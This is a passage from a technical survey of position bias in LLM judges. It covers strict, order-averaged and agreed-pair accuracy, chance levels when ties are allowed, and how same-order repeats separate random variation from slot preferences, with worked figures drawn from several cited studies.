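The three overall accuracies differ in how they treat flips. Strict accuracy counts a flip as an error, order-averaged accuracy counts it as half right, and accuracy on agreed pairs leaves it out. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) formally define strict accuracy, which they call "consistent accuracy". Each pair scores 1 if the verdicts in both orders match the known answer and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy is the average score over all pairs.

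### Strict accuracy plus half the flip rate

Order-averaged accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the two orders, so

½[(r + f) + (r + s)] = r + ½(f + s).

The sum f + s is the flip rate. A flip always produces one right verdict and one wrong one, so order-averaged accuracy equals strict accuracy plus half the flip rate, here 60% + 15% = 75%. This holds however the benchmark places its right answers.

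Settling each flip with a coin toss gives this same accuracy on average, as noted earlier, and so does a single call in a random order, which has an even chance of scoring r + f or r + s. The second call therefore does not make the full set of answers any more accurate. It sorts the pairs into a group where the judge is right 86% of the time and a group where its verdicts are worth no more than a coin toss:

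0.70 × 0.857 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.75.

The sorting is still useful to someone who can send the flipped comparisons to a better judge or a human reviewer. Accuracy on the full set rises only if the new verdicts on those comparisons are more accurate than coin tosses.

Rearranging the last equation gives accuracy on agreed pairs without any need for r and w:

accuracy on agreed pairs = ½ + (order-averaged accuracy − ½) / agreement rate.

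The example judge is 25 points above chance overall and about 36 points above chance (25/0.70) on the pairs where it picks the same answer in both orders. The formula also applies to judges that score below chance. A judge with an order-averaged accuracy of 45% and an agreement rate of 50% is right on only 40% of its agreed pairs, so discarding the pairs where it flips leaves a less accurate set of answers.

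The identity also explains a common way of scoring contests between models. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 1 point if the judge prefers its answer in both orders, 0 if the judge prefers the rival's answer in both, and 0.5 otherwise. When the judge always picks a winner, the average of these points is the order-averaged win rate. Each flip adds half a point whichever model is better, so frequent flips pull every win rate towards 50%. Gondara and colleagues therefore compare win rates only when they come from the same judge.

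### What uninformed judges score

A judge whose choices have nothing to do with correctness has an order-averaged accuracy of 50%, but its strict accuracy can be anything from 0% to 50%.

| How the judge chooses | Order-averaged | Strict | Agreement | On agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| At random, but the first slot 80% of the time | 50% | 16% | 32% | 50% |
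| Always the first slot | 50% | 0% | 0% | no agreed pairs |
| Always the same answer, for an irrelevant reason | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The coin-flipper is right in both orders with probability ½ × ½. The judge in the second row is right in both only if it picks the first slot in one order and the second slot in the other, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2. A judge in the last row might always prefer the answer that comes first in the alphabet. It never changes its verdict when the order is swapped, and it is right about half the time.

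Among uninformed judges, strict accuracy is always half the agreement rate, so 25% is the chance level only for a judge that agrees with itself half the time. Subtracting half the agreement rate from strict accuracy corrects for this:

r − ½(r + w) = ½(r − w) = order-averaged accuracy − ½.

For the example judge, 60% − 35% = 25 points, the same distance above chance as its order-averaged accuracy of 75%.

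Some real judges score close to 25%. Singh and colleagues paired one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, using hard mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Each test set had 2,500 pairs in both orders. Before any training as judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B had strict accuracies between 26% and 34%. These figures suggest near-random judging, but strict accuracy alone cannot confirm it. A judge with a strict accuracy of 27% has an order-averaged accuracy of 27% if it never flips, but 63.5% if it flips on every pair outside that 27%.

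The same uncertainty affects measurements of improvement. Singh and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on examples of good and bad judgments, and its strict accuracy on newer models' answers to unfamiliar mathematics problems rose from 38.0% to 71.1%. Its order-averaged accuracy could have been as high as 69.0% before training and was at least 71.1% afterwards, so the 33-point rise in strict accuracy guarantees a gain of only about 2 points in order-averaged accuracy. The real gain was probably much larger, but calculating it also requires the flip rates.

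### Chance agreement when ties are possible

A third verdict changes the chance level again. Suppose a judge ignores the answers, declares a tie with probability t, and otherwise picks either slot with equal probability. Its two verdicts agree if both are ties or if both pick the same answer, so the chance of agreement is

t² + ½(1 − t)².

If a judge picks verdicts at random, favoring neither answer, its verdicts in the two orders agree 50% of the time when it never declares a tie. This chance rate falls to a minimum of 33% when a third of its verdicts are ties, then rises to 66% when four fifths are ties and 100% when all are.

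Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, tested whether giving a coding agent a file about a named expert changes its answers. Four AI judges compared pairs of answers in both orders and could declare ties. They decided which answer gave the better advice and, separately, which better reflected the expert's way of thinking. Some answers came from engineering tasks with supporting material and others from short, open requests for advice. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

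| Judge | Engineering: better advice | Engineering: closer to the expert | Open requests: better advice | Open requests: closer to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70% | 72% | 60% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 58% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 72% | 54% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 42% | 35% | 71% |

Kassis warns against comparing these figures with 50%, because the chance level depends on how often each judge uses wins, losses and ties. Claude's 54% on engineering advice would be well above chance if half its verdicts were ties, which would put chance at 37.5%, but well below chance if four fifths were ties, which would put it at 66%. DeepSeek's 32% is easier to interpret because it is no higher than the agreement expected from a judge that picks at random without favoring a slot, whatever its tie rate.

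On the open requests, DeepSeek agreed with itself 35% of the time about advice and 71% of the time about resemblance to the expert. An agreement rate therefore applies only to the judge, question and set of pairs it was measured on.

An auditor can estimate the chance level of agreement from how often the judge picks each slot or calls a tie. If the judge picks the first slot in 50% of all verdicts, picks the second in 20% and calls a tie in 30%, independent random verdicts in those proportions would agree on 0.30² + 2 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 29% of pairs.

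Ties can also raise the chance level of strict accuracy. JudgeBench gives full credit for a right verdict in one order and a tie in the other, so a judge choosing at random scores 25% if it never declares a tie, but 33% if a third of its verdicts are ties.

### Different scores in the same table

Published tables sometimes place single-order and strict accuracies side by side. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to reason before judging. In their main comparison with other judges, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for their smaller judge, scores 69.5% on RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench. According to a note under the table, the RewardBench figure comes from one random order per pair, while the JudgeBench figure is strict accuracy. Random guessing would score 50% on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench.

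JudgeBench is also the harder benchmark, so the change of score explains only part of the 37-point gap. We can estimate how much from a second table in the same paper, which gives the same judges' accuracy in each order, strict accuracy and flip rate. The figures below are for JudgeBench. The order-averaged accuracy and the last column are calculated from the published numbers. The last column is the sum of the two single-order accuracies minus twice the strict accuracy.

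| Judge | One order | Other order | Order-averaged | Strict | Reported flips | Flips by the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% | 42.3% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 45.1% |
| EvalPlanner-8B, an earlier trained judge | 38.2% | 62.8% | 50.5% | 30.3% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| J1-8B, trained on one order per pair | 48.3% | 59.4% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| J1-8B, trained on both orders | 63.1% | 51.4% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 30.5% |
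| J1-8B, rewarded only if right in both | 52.3% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| J1-70B, trained on both orders | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

On the same pairs, Llama's order-averaged accuracy is 54.9% and its strict accuracy is 32.3%, so the choice of score accounts for about 23 of the 37 points between 69.5% and 32.3%. The other 15 or so points are the gap between two comparable scores, 69.5% and 54.9%, and reflect the difference between the benchmarks.

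The reported flip rates are lower than the identity requires, by 7.7 points for Llama and 9.9 for EvalPlanner. Unreadable verdicts could explain the difference. If one verdict is right and the other unreadable, the pair adds to the accuracy in one order but isn't counted as a flip. The discrepancy affects any score calculated from the table. For example, Llama's accuracy on agreed pairs is 52% if every pair outside its reported flips counts as agreed, but 59% if the flip rate is calculated from the identity. Published figures are therefore worth checking against the identity before they are reused.

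The same paper shows that strict accuracy can rise without any gain in order-averaged accuracy. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs built from tests with checkable answers, J1-8B had a strict accuracy of 39.1% after ordinary training on both orders and 43.9% after training that rewarded it only when it was right in both. Its order-averaged accuracy was slightly lower with the second method, at 58.3% compared with 58.8%. The judge flipped less often, but a single call in a random order was no more likely to be right.

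Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, which score each answer on its own and so cannot have a position bias. These judges can give both answers the same score, and the paper treats such ties as the counterpart of flips. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge has a strict accuracy of 53.8%, almost 10 points more than the best 8B pairwise judge. But the pointwise judge ties on only 9.4% of pairs, while the pairwise judge flips on 28.7%. With half credit for ties and flips, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. At 70B, the pointwise judge leads by 3.8 points on strict accuracy and trails by just under a point with half credit. Pointwise scoring is clearly better for a user who discards every unsettled pair, but its advantage nearly disappears at 8B and reverses at 70B for a user who needs an answer to every pair and will break ties at random.

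### Limits on a missing strict accuracy

When a paper gives the accuracy in each order but no strict accuracy, the two figures still limit what it can be. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies in the two orders, then

max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(A₁, A₂).

Strict accuracy, the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders, can be no higher than the judge's accuracy in either order alone. It is lowest when the errors in the two orders fall on different pairs.

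*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports both accuracies for models that judge which of two generated images people preferred. The last two columns follow from the limits.

| Judge | Benchmark's order | Reversed order | Strict accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.4–49.9% | 34.6–65.6% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 44.8–56.1% | 32.6–55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 53.2–61.5% | 30.2–46.8% |
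| GPT-5 with guided criteria | 93.4% | 84.1% | 77.5–84.1% | 9.3–22.5% |

In the last row, GPT-5 also received a list of criteria that a model wrote using examples of human preferences. Its lowest possible strict accuracy with the list is 21 points above the highest possible without it, so the improvement is certain even though neither exact figure is known.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* measures position bias as the gap between the two accuracies. The flip rate is at least as large as this gap and may be much larger. The gap also depends on where the benchmark places its right answers. If they are evenly divided between the slots, a judge's bias helps it on half the pairs in each order and hurts it on the other half, so its two accuracies are about equal. On PPE Correctness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, but its strict accuracy was 30.2%. Similar accuracies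 are evidence of stability only if the right answer always comes first in one order and second in the other.

### An evaluator that learned to prefer the first reply

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects an earlier result of his own that had hidden an extreme position bias. The evaluator is a small trained network with 4.7 million parameters, rather than a prompted judge. It reads a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, and produces a score for two replies to the same request. A positive score means the network picks the first reply, and a negative score means the second.

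The first version of the paper reported that the evaluator chose the reply people had preferred 95.2% of the time. Training had shown the two replies in random order, but the test always put the preferred reply first. The third version, from November 2026, repeats the test on 8,552 pairs in both orders. Accuracy is 94.9% when the preferred reply comes first and 19.2% when it comes second. On 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picks whichever reply comes first in both orders.

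These three figures determine all four outcomes:

- r = 94.9% − 75.8% = 19.1%
- s = 19.2% − 19.1% = 0.1%
- f = 75.8%
- w = 100% − 19.1% − 0.1% − 75.8% = 5.0%

The evaluator picks the same reply in both orders on only 24% of pairs, and 79% of those choices are correct, so strict accuracy is about 19%. Order-averaged accuracy is (94.9% + 19.2%)/2, or about 57%.

The evaluator does better than chance, even though its strict accuracy of 19% is lower than a coin-flipper's 25%. An uninformed judge with the same 24% agreement rate would have a strict accuracy of only 12%. The evaluator is 7 points above that, and its order-averaged accuracy is also 7 points above the 50% expected by chance.

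Kirin's corrected headline figure, 64.7%, is higher than the order-averaged 57% because it uses the scores themselves. Write S(c, r) for the score when the chosen (preferred) reply comes first and the rejected one second, and S(r, c) for the score after the swap. Kirin splits the scores into two parts:

content part = ½[S(c, r) − S(r, c)]

order part = ½[S(c, r) + S(r, c)].

A judge's preference for a reply changes sign when that reply moves to the other slot, while its preference for a slot keeps the same sign. Subtracting the two orders' scores therefore cancels the slot preference and leaves the reply preference, or content part, and adding them does the opposite. The averaged-score method picks the preferred reply whenever the content part is positive.

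Suppose the scores are +2.0 with the preferred reply first and +0.6 with it second. Both are positive, so the evaluator picks the first slot both times and the verdicts cancel. The content part is ½(2.0 − 0.6) = 0.7, which favors the preferred reply, but the order part is larger, at 1.3, so the verdicts don't show this preference. Like averaged probabilities, the scores keep the strength of each preference, which the verdicts leave out.

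Averaging leaves agreed pairs unchanged, so the whole gain comes from the 75.9% of pairs that flip. To reach 64.7% overall, the averaged scores must be right on about 60% of the flipped pairs, or (64.7 − 19.1)/75.9, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Averaging has less room to improve the accuracy of judges that seldom flip, such as JEV.

Kirin also tested copies of the evaluator saved after each of the five passes through its training data.

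| Training pass | Preferred reply first | Order-averaged | Averaged score | Mean order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

With the preferred reply always first, accuracy appears to peak after the second pass and then collapse because the preference for the first slot rises and falls. The averaged-score accuracy has no peak. The first version of the paper had instead credited the peak to a training schedule that happened to stop at the right time. The last two rows also show that averaging scores helps little once that preference is gone, with the order-averaged accuracy within 0.2 points of the averaged-score accuracy.

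The first version's check for order effects could not detect a constant preference for the first slot. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after, as would be expected from an evaluator that follows content. But adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so a constant preference would not affect it. Comparing the accuracies in the two orders would have revealed the preference.

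### Content and slot in prompted judges

The same split works for a prompted judge if its verdicts are coded as numbers. For a judge that must pick one answer, each verdict can be +1 for the first slot and −1 for the second. If the right answer comes first in the original order, a pair in r has a content part of +1, a pair in w has a content part of −1, and both have a slot part of zero. Flips have a content part of zero and a slot part of +1 or −1. Averaged over all pairs, the content part is r − w, which is twice the difference between order-averaged accuracy and 50%. The average slot part is f − s, which measures the judge's lean towards one slot and, as before, can be zero even when flips are frequent.

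Graded verdicts carry more information. Gondara and colleagues asked three judges whether response A was much better (+2), slightly better (+1), equal (0), slightly worse (−1) or much worse (−2) than response B. Each judge compared each of 500 candidate answers with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, in both orders. If q is the preference for the candidate and b the preference for slot A, the verdict is q + b when the candidate is in slot A and −q + b when it is in slot B. Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b.

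| Judge | Mean content part q | Mean slot part b | Correlation of q with quality gap | Ties when an answer meets itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

The quality gap is the difference between the scores that GPT-4 had given the candidate and the reference. The reference was usually one of the better answers, so a sound judge should produce a negative mean q. DeepSeek and Qwen lean slightly towards slot B, but their preferences follow the quality gap moderately well. Nemotron leans strongly towards slot A, and its content part is almost unrelated to quality. Gondara and colleagues conclude that Nemotron's scores mostly reflect position.

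A judge that compares an answer with itself should declare a tie, and any other verdict can only reflect position. Nemotron declared a winner in more than half of 4,000 such comparisons. Its mean verdict was +0.92, close to the +0.89 from the swaps. The two methods give different results for DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek's slot part in the swaps was −0.33, but its mean verdict on identical answers was at most 0.08 from zero, because only 4.2% of those verdicts were not ties and none could exceed 2 in size. A fixed bonus for one slot therefore does not describe DeepSeek or Qwen well. They may detect when two texts are identical and lean towards slot B only when the answers differ.

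Gondara and colleagues acknowledge that the model also treats the five verdicts as equally spaced and can give wrong results at the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge's true content part is 2 and its slot part is 1. The first verdict should be 2 + 1 = 3, but the scale stops at 2. The second is −2 + 1 = −1. The formulas then return a content part of 1.5 and a slot part of 0.5, both too small.

Even a modest slot part can decide which answers win when every pair appears in only one order. Gondara and colleagues also ran small tournaments in which the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt once, always with the earlier-listed answer in slot A. Each tournament had four answers, and their listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, so each position in the list should have produced about 25% of the winners. DeepSeek chose the last answer in the list 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron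 chose the first 67.5% of the time.

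## Separating position effects from random variation

A flip shows that a judge's two verdicts on a pair differ, but not why. The coin-tossing judge from the previous section has no preference for either slot, yet it flips on half its pairs and agrees with itself on the rest by luck. Another judge might follow the content on half its pairs and pick the first slot on the rest. It would flip just as often, but because of position rather than chance.

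The right remedy depends on the cause. Repeating a call and taking the majority reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a slot preference if every call shows the answers in the same order. An auditor can tell the causes apart by comparing f with s, and by repeating some requests without swapping the answers.

### Comparing first-slot and second-slot flips

If order has no effect on a judge, it picks the right answer with the same probability p wherever that answer appears. To pick the first slot both times, it must be right when the right answer comes first and wrong when it comes second, which happens with probability p(1 − p). Picking the second slot both times has the same probability. So f and s should be equal apart from sampling error, however accurate the judge is, and an uneven split is evidence of a position effect. The auditor can test the split the same way as checking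 whether a coin is fair, by calculating how often chance would divide the same number of flips at least this unevenly. The test needs no answer key because it uses only the slots the judge picked.

*BayesJudge* reports the counts needed for three such tests. Claude Haiku 4.5's counts, given earlier, are so lopsided that no calculation is needed. GPT-4o-mini, judging the same pairs of news summaries, picked the second slot both times on 273 pairs and the first slot both times on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split was much milder, at 68 to 38, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

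The smaller count also limits how many pairs a judge could have guessed on. A judge that guesses on a pair has a one in four chance of picking the first slot both times, so GPT-4o-mini's 27 first-slot flips mean it guessed on at most about 108 pairs. Those guesses would account for about 27 of its 273 second-slot flips, and the rest must be due to order. For DeepSeek, guessing could account for all 38 first-slot flips and 38 of the 68 second-slot flips.

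Comparing f with s fails when position effects favor different slots on different pairs. A judge that favors the first slot on coding questions and the second on essays could have f = s and look unbiased. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on MT-bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. They found that the direction of the position preference was highly volatile, even for a single judge on different tasks.

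Their measure of direction, preference fairness, runs from −1 if every pair flips toward the first slot to 1 if every pair flips toward the second. It multiplies each slot's share of all pairs by that slot's share of the flips, then takes the difference:

s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s) = (s² − f²)/(f + s) = s − f.

The final rescaling to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing, because s − f already has that range. Preference fairness is therefore the imbalance between the slots with its sign reversed, and opposite position effects can cancel out in it too. Shi and colleagues report it alongside position consistency, their name for the agreement rate, which falls with every flip in either direction. Calculating the imbalance separately for each task also helps, although effects can still cancel within a task.

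### Repeating the same order

A same-order repeat sends the judge the same request a second time. Order cannot explain a change of verdict between the two calls, so the flip rate for repeats is a baseline for the flip rate when the order is swapped.

The arithmetic is simple for a single pair. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks the right answer when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. If the calls are independent, then

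flip rate under swapping = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

flip rate under repeats, averaged over the two orders = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p₁ − p₂)², the square of the expected value of f − s for that pair. The imbalance therefore averages the effect of order over all pairs, while the excess of swap flips over repeat flips averages the square of that effect. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the imbalance, but their squares cannot, so repeats reveal position effects that the imbalance misses.

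Squaring makes small effects hard to see. If order shifts the judge's probability by 10 points in the same direction on every pair, f − s is 10 points but the excess is 1 point, so an audit should report both.

The judge in the earlier voting example (p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.20) changes its verdict 77% of the time when the order is swapped and 21% of the time when the same order is repeated. The difference of 56 percentage points is the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂ (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

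Repeating only one order can give a misleading baseline. Suppose a judge is right half the time when the correct answer comes first (p₁ = 0.5) and always right when it comes second (p₂ = 1). Its verdict flips half the time whether the auditor swaps the order or repeats the first one, so the excess appears to be zero despite a large order effect. The auditor can avoid this by repeating both orders, or by repeating each pair once in a randomly chosen order, which gives the same baseline on average with half the extra calls.

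Repeating comparisons can change how we interpret a result. Random variation explained more than half of Claude Haiku 5.5's changed verdicts in the figures from Lukassen and colleagues given earlier, but little of Qwen3.5's in the study of edited images.

### A model of content, locks and guesses

A simple model shows why repeats also matter for accuracy. It is only an illustration, and real judges will not fit it exactly. It sorts pairs into four groups:

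- The content decides a share g of pairs, and the judge is right on a proportion a of them in both orders.
- The judge is locked to the first slot on some pairs and always picks it.
- The judge is locked to the second slot on others.
- The judge guesses on a share u, tossing a fair coin for each verdict.

A guessed pair is equally likely to have any of the four outcomes, so

r = ga + u/4

w = g(1 − a) + u/4

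f = share locked to the first slot + u/4

s = share locked to the second slot + u/4.

These equations have one unknown too many. The shares g, u and the two locks sum to 1, which leaves four unknowns including a, but the four outcomes also sum to 1 and so supply only three independent facts. Solving for a gives

a = (r − u/4) / (r + w − u/2),

which depends on u. Take a judge with r = 0.50, w = 0.20, f = 0.20 and s = 0.10. All three rows below fit those outcomes exactly.

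| Guessed, u | Decided by content, g | Accuracy on those pairs, a | Locked to first slot | Locked to second slot | Flip rate under repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.10 | 0 | 20% |

The guessed share cannot exceed 0.40 here, because a larger share would produce more second-slot flips than the judge made. Within that limit, the both-order audit alone cannot show whether the judge is right on 71% or 80% of the pairs it decides by content. Its accuracy on agreed pairs is 71%, but that figure includes guesses that happened to agree, and only half of those are right.

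The auditor can separate position effects from random variation by repeating comparisons in the same order. Verdicts on pairs decided by content and on locked pairs never change under repeats, while verdicts on guessed pairs change half the time, so u is twice the repeat flip rate. If this judge changes 10% of its verdicts under repeats, u is 20% and a is 75%. The total locked share is the swap flip rate minus the repeat flip rate, which here is 30% − 10% = 20%.

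Estimating u takes a reasonable number of repeated pairs, because u is twice the repeat flip rate and so has twice its error. With 200 repeated pairs, an observed flip rate of 10% is compatible with a guessed share u between about 0.12 and 0.28. Over that range, a rises only from 73% to 77%.

### How the model can fail

Few real judges divide their pairs this neatly, since a judge may lean toward the right answer without always choosing it. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 90% of the time on every pair, in either order. Then r = 0.81, w = 0.01 and f = s = 0.09, and 18% of verdicts change under repeats. The model treats those changes as the result of guessing, which gives u = 0.36 and an accuracy of 112%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the auditor can at least tell that the model does not fit.

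Guesses may also favor a slot. If a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot 80% of the time, its verdict changes in 32% of comparisons repeated in the same order and 68% of those repeated with the order swapped. Fitting the model to these rates gives a share of −12% locked to the second slot, which is impossible. The squared-difference formula still holds for both of these judges, because it assumes only that calls are independent.

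In the most serious failure, repeated runs make arbitrary verdicts look reliable, and the auditor sees no sign of a problem. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least variable, a judge with no real preference may return the same arbitrary verdict every time. Swapping the answers changes the prompt and may produce a different arbitrary verdict. Such pairs look perfectly stable when each order is repeated, but across the two orders their verdicts are distributed like guesses, with a quarter in each outcome. The auditor would set u to zero and count chance agreements between the two orders as decisions based on content.

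Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning or the order of the answers can expose these hidden guesses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts, running each prompt 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Letting the judge declare a tie can also expose guesses. A proof in *BayesJudge* shows that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have declared a tie, since any tie rate is compatible with the same split between two answers.

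The model also assumes that conditions stay the same between calls. The judge will look more stable than it is if the service returns a saved reply instead of running it again, and less stable if an update changes the judge between two rounds. "Content" covers anything that stays with an answer when the order is swapped, including its length. If a judge always picks the longer answer, all of its verdicts count toward the share g, and its accuracy a is how often the longer answer is the right choice.

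### Repeats in published audits

Shi and colleagues repeated requests to check whether their judges' position bias was more than chance. They took three questions per task and four candidate models, ran each request three times at temperature 1, and recorded the share of runs in which the judge gave its most frequent verdict. They call the average of these shares "repetition stability" and treat a high value as a precondition for interpreting their other two measures. They conclude that position bias in capable judges does not come from random variation.

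A judge that guesses at random between two options has an average repetition stability of 75% over three runs, because its verdicts all match a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The same judge has a position consistency of 50%, so the two scores are not directly comparable. With three runs and two options, doubling the shortfall from 100% converts repetition stability to a repeat flip rate. A stability of 95% therefore means that 10% of verdicts change between two runs.

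Shi and colleagues also report that the gap in quality between the answers strongly affects position consistency. This is plausible, since a judge that sees little difference in quality may choose by position, but part of the association comes from how they measure the gap. They infer it from the judge's own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win for each side. In a two-way comparison, the gap is then half the difference between the two sides' consistent win rates, so it can never exceed half the agreement rate. If a judge flips on 60% of pairs, the measured gap cannot exceed 20 points, however much the answers differ in quality.

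*MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a judge that is consistent when a comparison is repeated but not when its order is swapped. In the benchmark, models cut long videos down to short ones that convey a given message. A Gemini model compared cuts by Gemini-3-pro with cuts by professional editors. Across three runs in the same order, any two runs agreed on 83% to 87% of verdicts. But the professional's cut won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second.

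The swing of 35.4 points equals f − s, so the judge must change its choice of video on at least 35.4% of pairs when the videos swap places, compared with 13% to 17% when the order stays the same. In the illustrative model, the judge guesses on 26% to 34% of pairs and picks the same slot regardless of content on at least 35.4%, so its choice depends on content for at most 31% to 39% of pairs.

These figures also contradict the paper's main results, which report that Gemini-3-pro's cut won in both orders in 72.8% of comparisons. Its cut won only 44.4% of comparisons when the professional's cut came first, so it cannot have won more than 44.4% in both orders. The supplement instead gives 62.1%, the average over the two orders.

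To compare the judge with human viewers, Ogata and colleagues ran each comparison three times, always showing the professional's cut first, and took the majority verdict. It matched the viewers' preferences 59.9% of the time. Repeating a comparison in the same order reduces random variation but not the first-slot advantage, which was the larger problem here.

Yagubyan ran many more repeats on fewer pairs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their question. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but two runs on the same question disagree more often than that. If 14% of verdicts oppose the majority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time.

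Individual questions varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each judge also had 8 questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. This pattern supports the idea that settled and guessed pairs form separate groups, although some questions fell in between.

Yagubyan also calculated how many runs it takes to reproduce the majority verdict of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, it took 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. If a judge is guessing, the majority of 50 runs is also due to chance, and there is no stable verdict to recover. These figures don't show whether the majority was correct.

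The study cannot cleanly separate random variation from position effects because, according to its methods section, the order of the answers varied at random between runs. Some of the 13.6% may therefore come from position. If a judge always picked the first answer shown for a pair, its verdicts would split about evenly between the two answers. The same problem affects the runs at temperature 0, where 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's still opposed the majority. Yagubyan attributes this remainder to small numerical differences in the service, but a judge that always picked the same position on some pairs would produce the same pattern, and one question split 50–50.

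The reported position bias is also ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions (p = 0.024), but Yagubyan describes A both as the answer shown first and as the one GPT-4o-mini had written. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have favored its own answer. Recording the order of every run and analyzing the two orders separately would have resolved both ambiguities.

### Correcting accuracy for random reversals

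Repeats can also correct the accuracy measured in each order. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, assume that a judge has an underlying verdict on every request and that each call reverses it with probability q. They call these reversals flipping noise. If P is the accuracy of the underlying verdicts, the observed accuracy is A = P(1 − q) + (1 − P)q, and solving for P gives

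P = (A − q) / (1 − 2q).

The judge in the table above is right 70% of the time when the right answer comes first (r + f) and 60% when it comes second (r + s). With q = 0.10, the corrected accuracies are 75% and 62.5%. The correction widens the gap between the orders from 10 points to 12.5 because random reversals pull both accuracies toward 50%. Random variation therefore inflates one of the usual measures of position bias, the flip rate, and shrinks the other, the gap between orders.

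The right value of q depends on where the reversals occur. If they all occur on pairs where the judge is guessing, q equals the flip rate under repeats, and the formula gives the exact accuracy on the other pairs. If every pair is equally prone to reversal, two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A repeat flip rate of 10% then means q is about 5%, and the corrected accuracies are 72% and 61%. Two calls per order cannot distinguish these cases, but five or more can, because guessed pairs often split 3–2, while rare reversals mostly produce 5–0 or 4–1 splits. In Yagubyan's results, reversals appear to cluster on certain pairs.

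Wei and colleagues measured how repeatable GPT-4o's verdicts were by running it five times in each order on 1,000 pairs from each of two human-preference datasets. Its self-consistency, defined as 1 − q, was 96.7–97.7% at temperature 0 and 91.4–94.6% at temperature 0.7. Self-consistency was slightly higher at every setting when the preferred answer came first, so they estimate q separately for each order. Strict accuracy hardly changed with temperature, going from 66.5% to 65.7% on one dataset and from 57.3% to 57.7% on the other.

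For their main comparison, they tested three models with 8 or 10 prompts each. To save money, they estimated q for each combination of model and prompt on 200 pairs and applied it to all 1,000. That is reasonable if the 200 pairs are a random sample of the 1,000, but an auditor should not apply the same q to a different set of pairs, where more comparisons may be close.

### What swapped calls identify

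*BayesJudge* takes a different view of position bias. Instead of locking some pairs to a slot, it assumes that order shifts the judge's preference by the same amount on every pair. Let θ be the strength of the preference for answer A on a particular pair, and β the judge's preference for the first slot. The log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are

2θ + 2β when A comes first

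2θ − 2β when A comes second.

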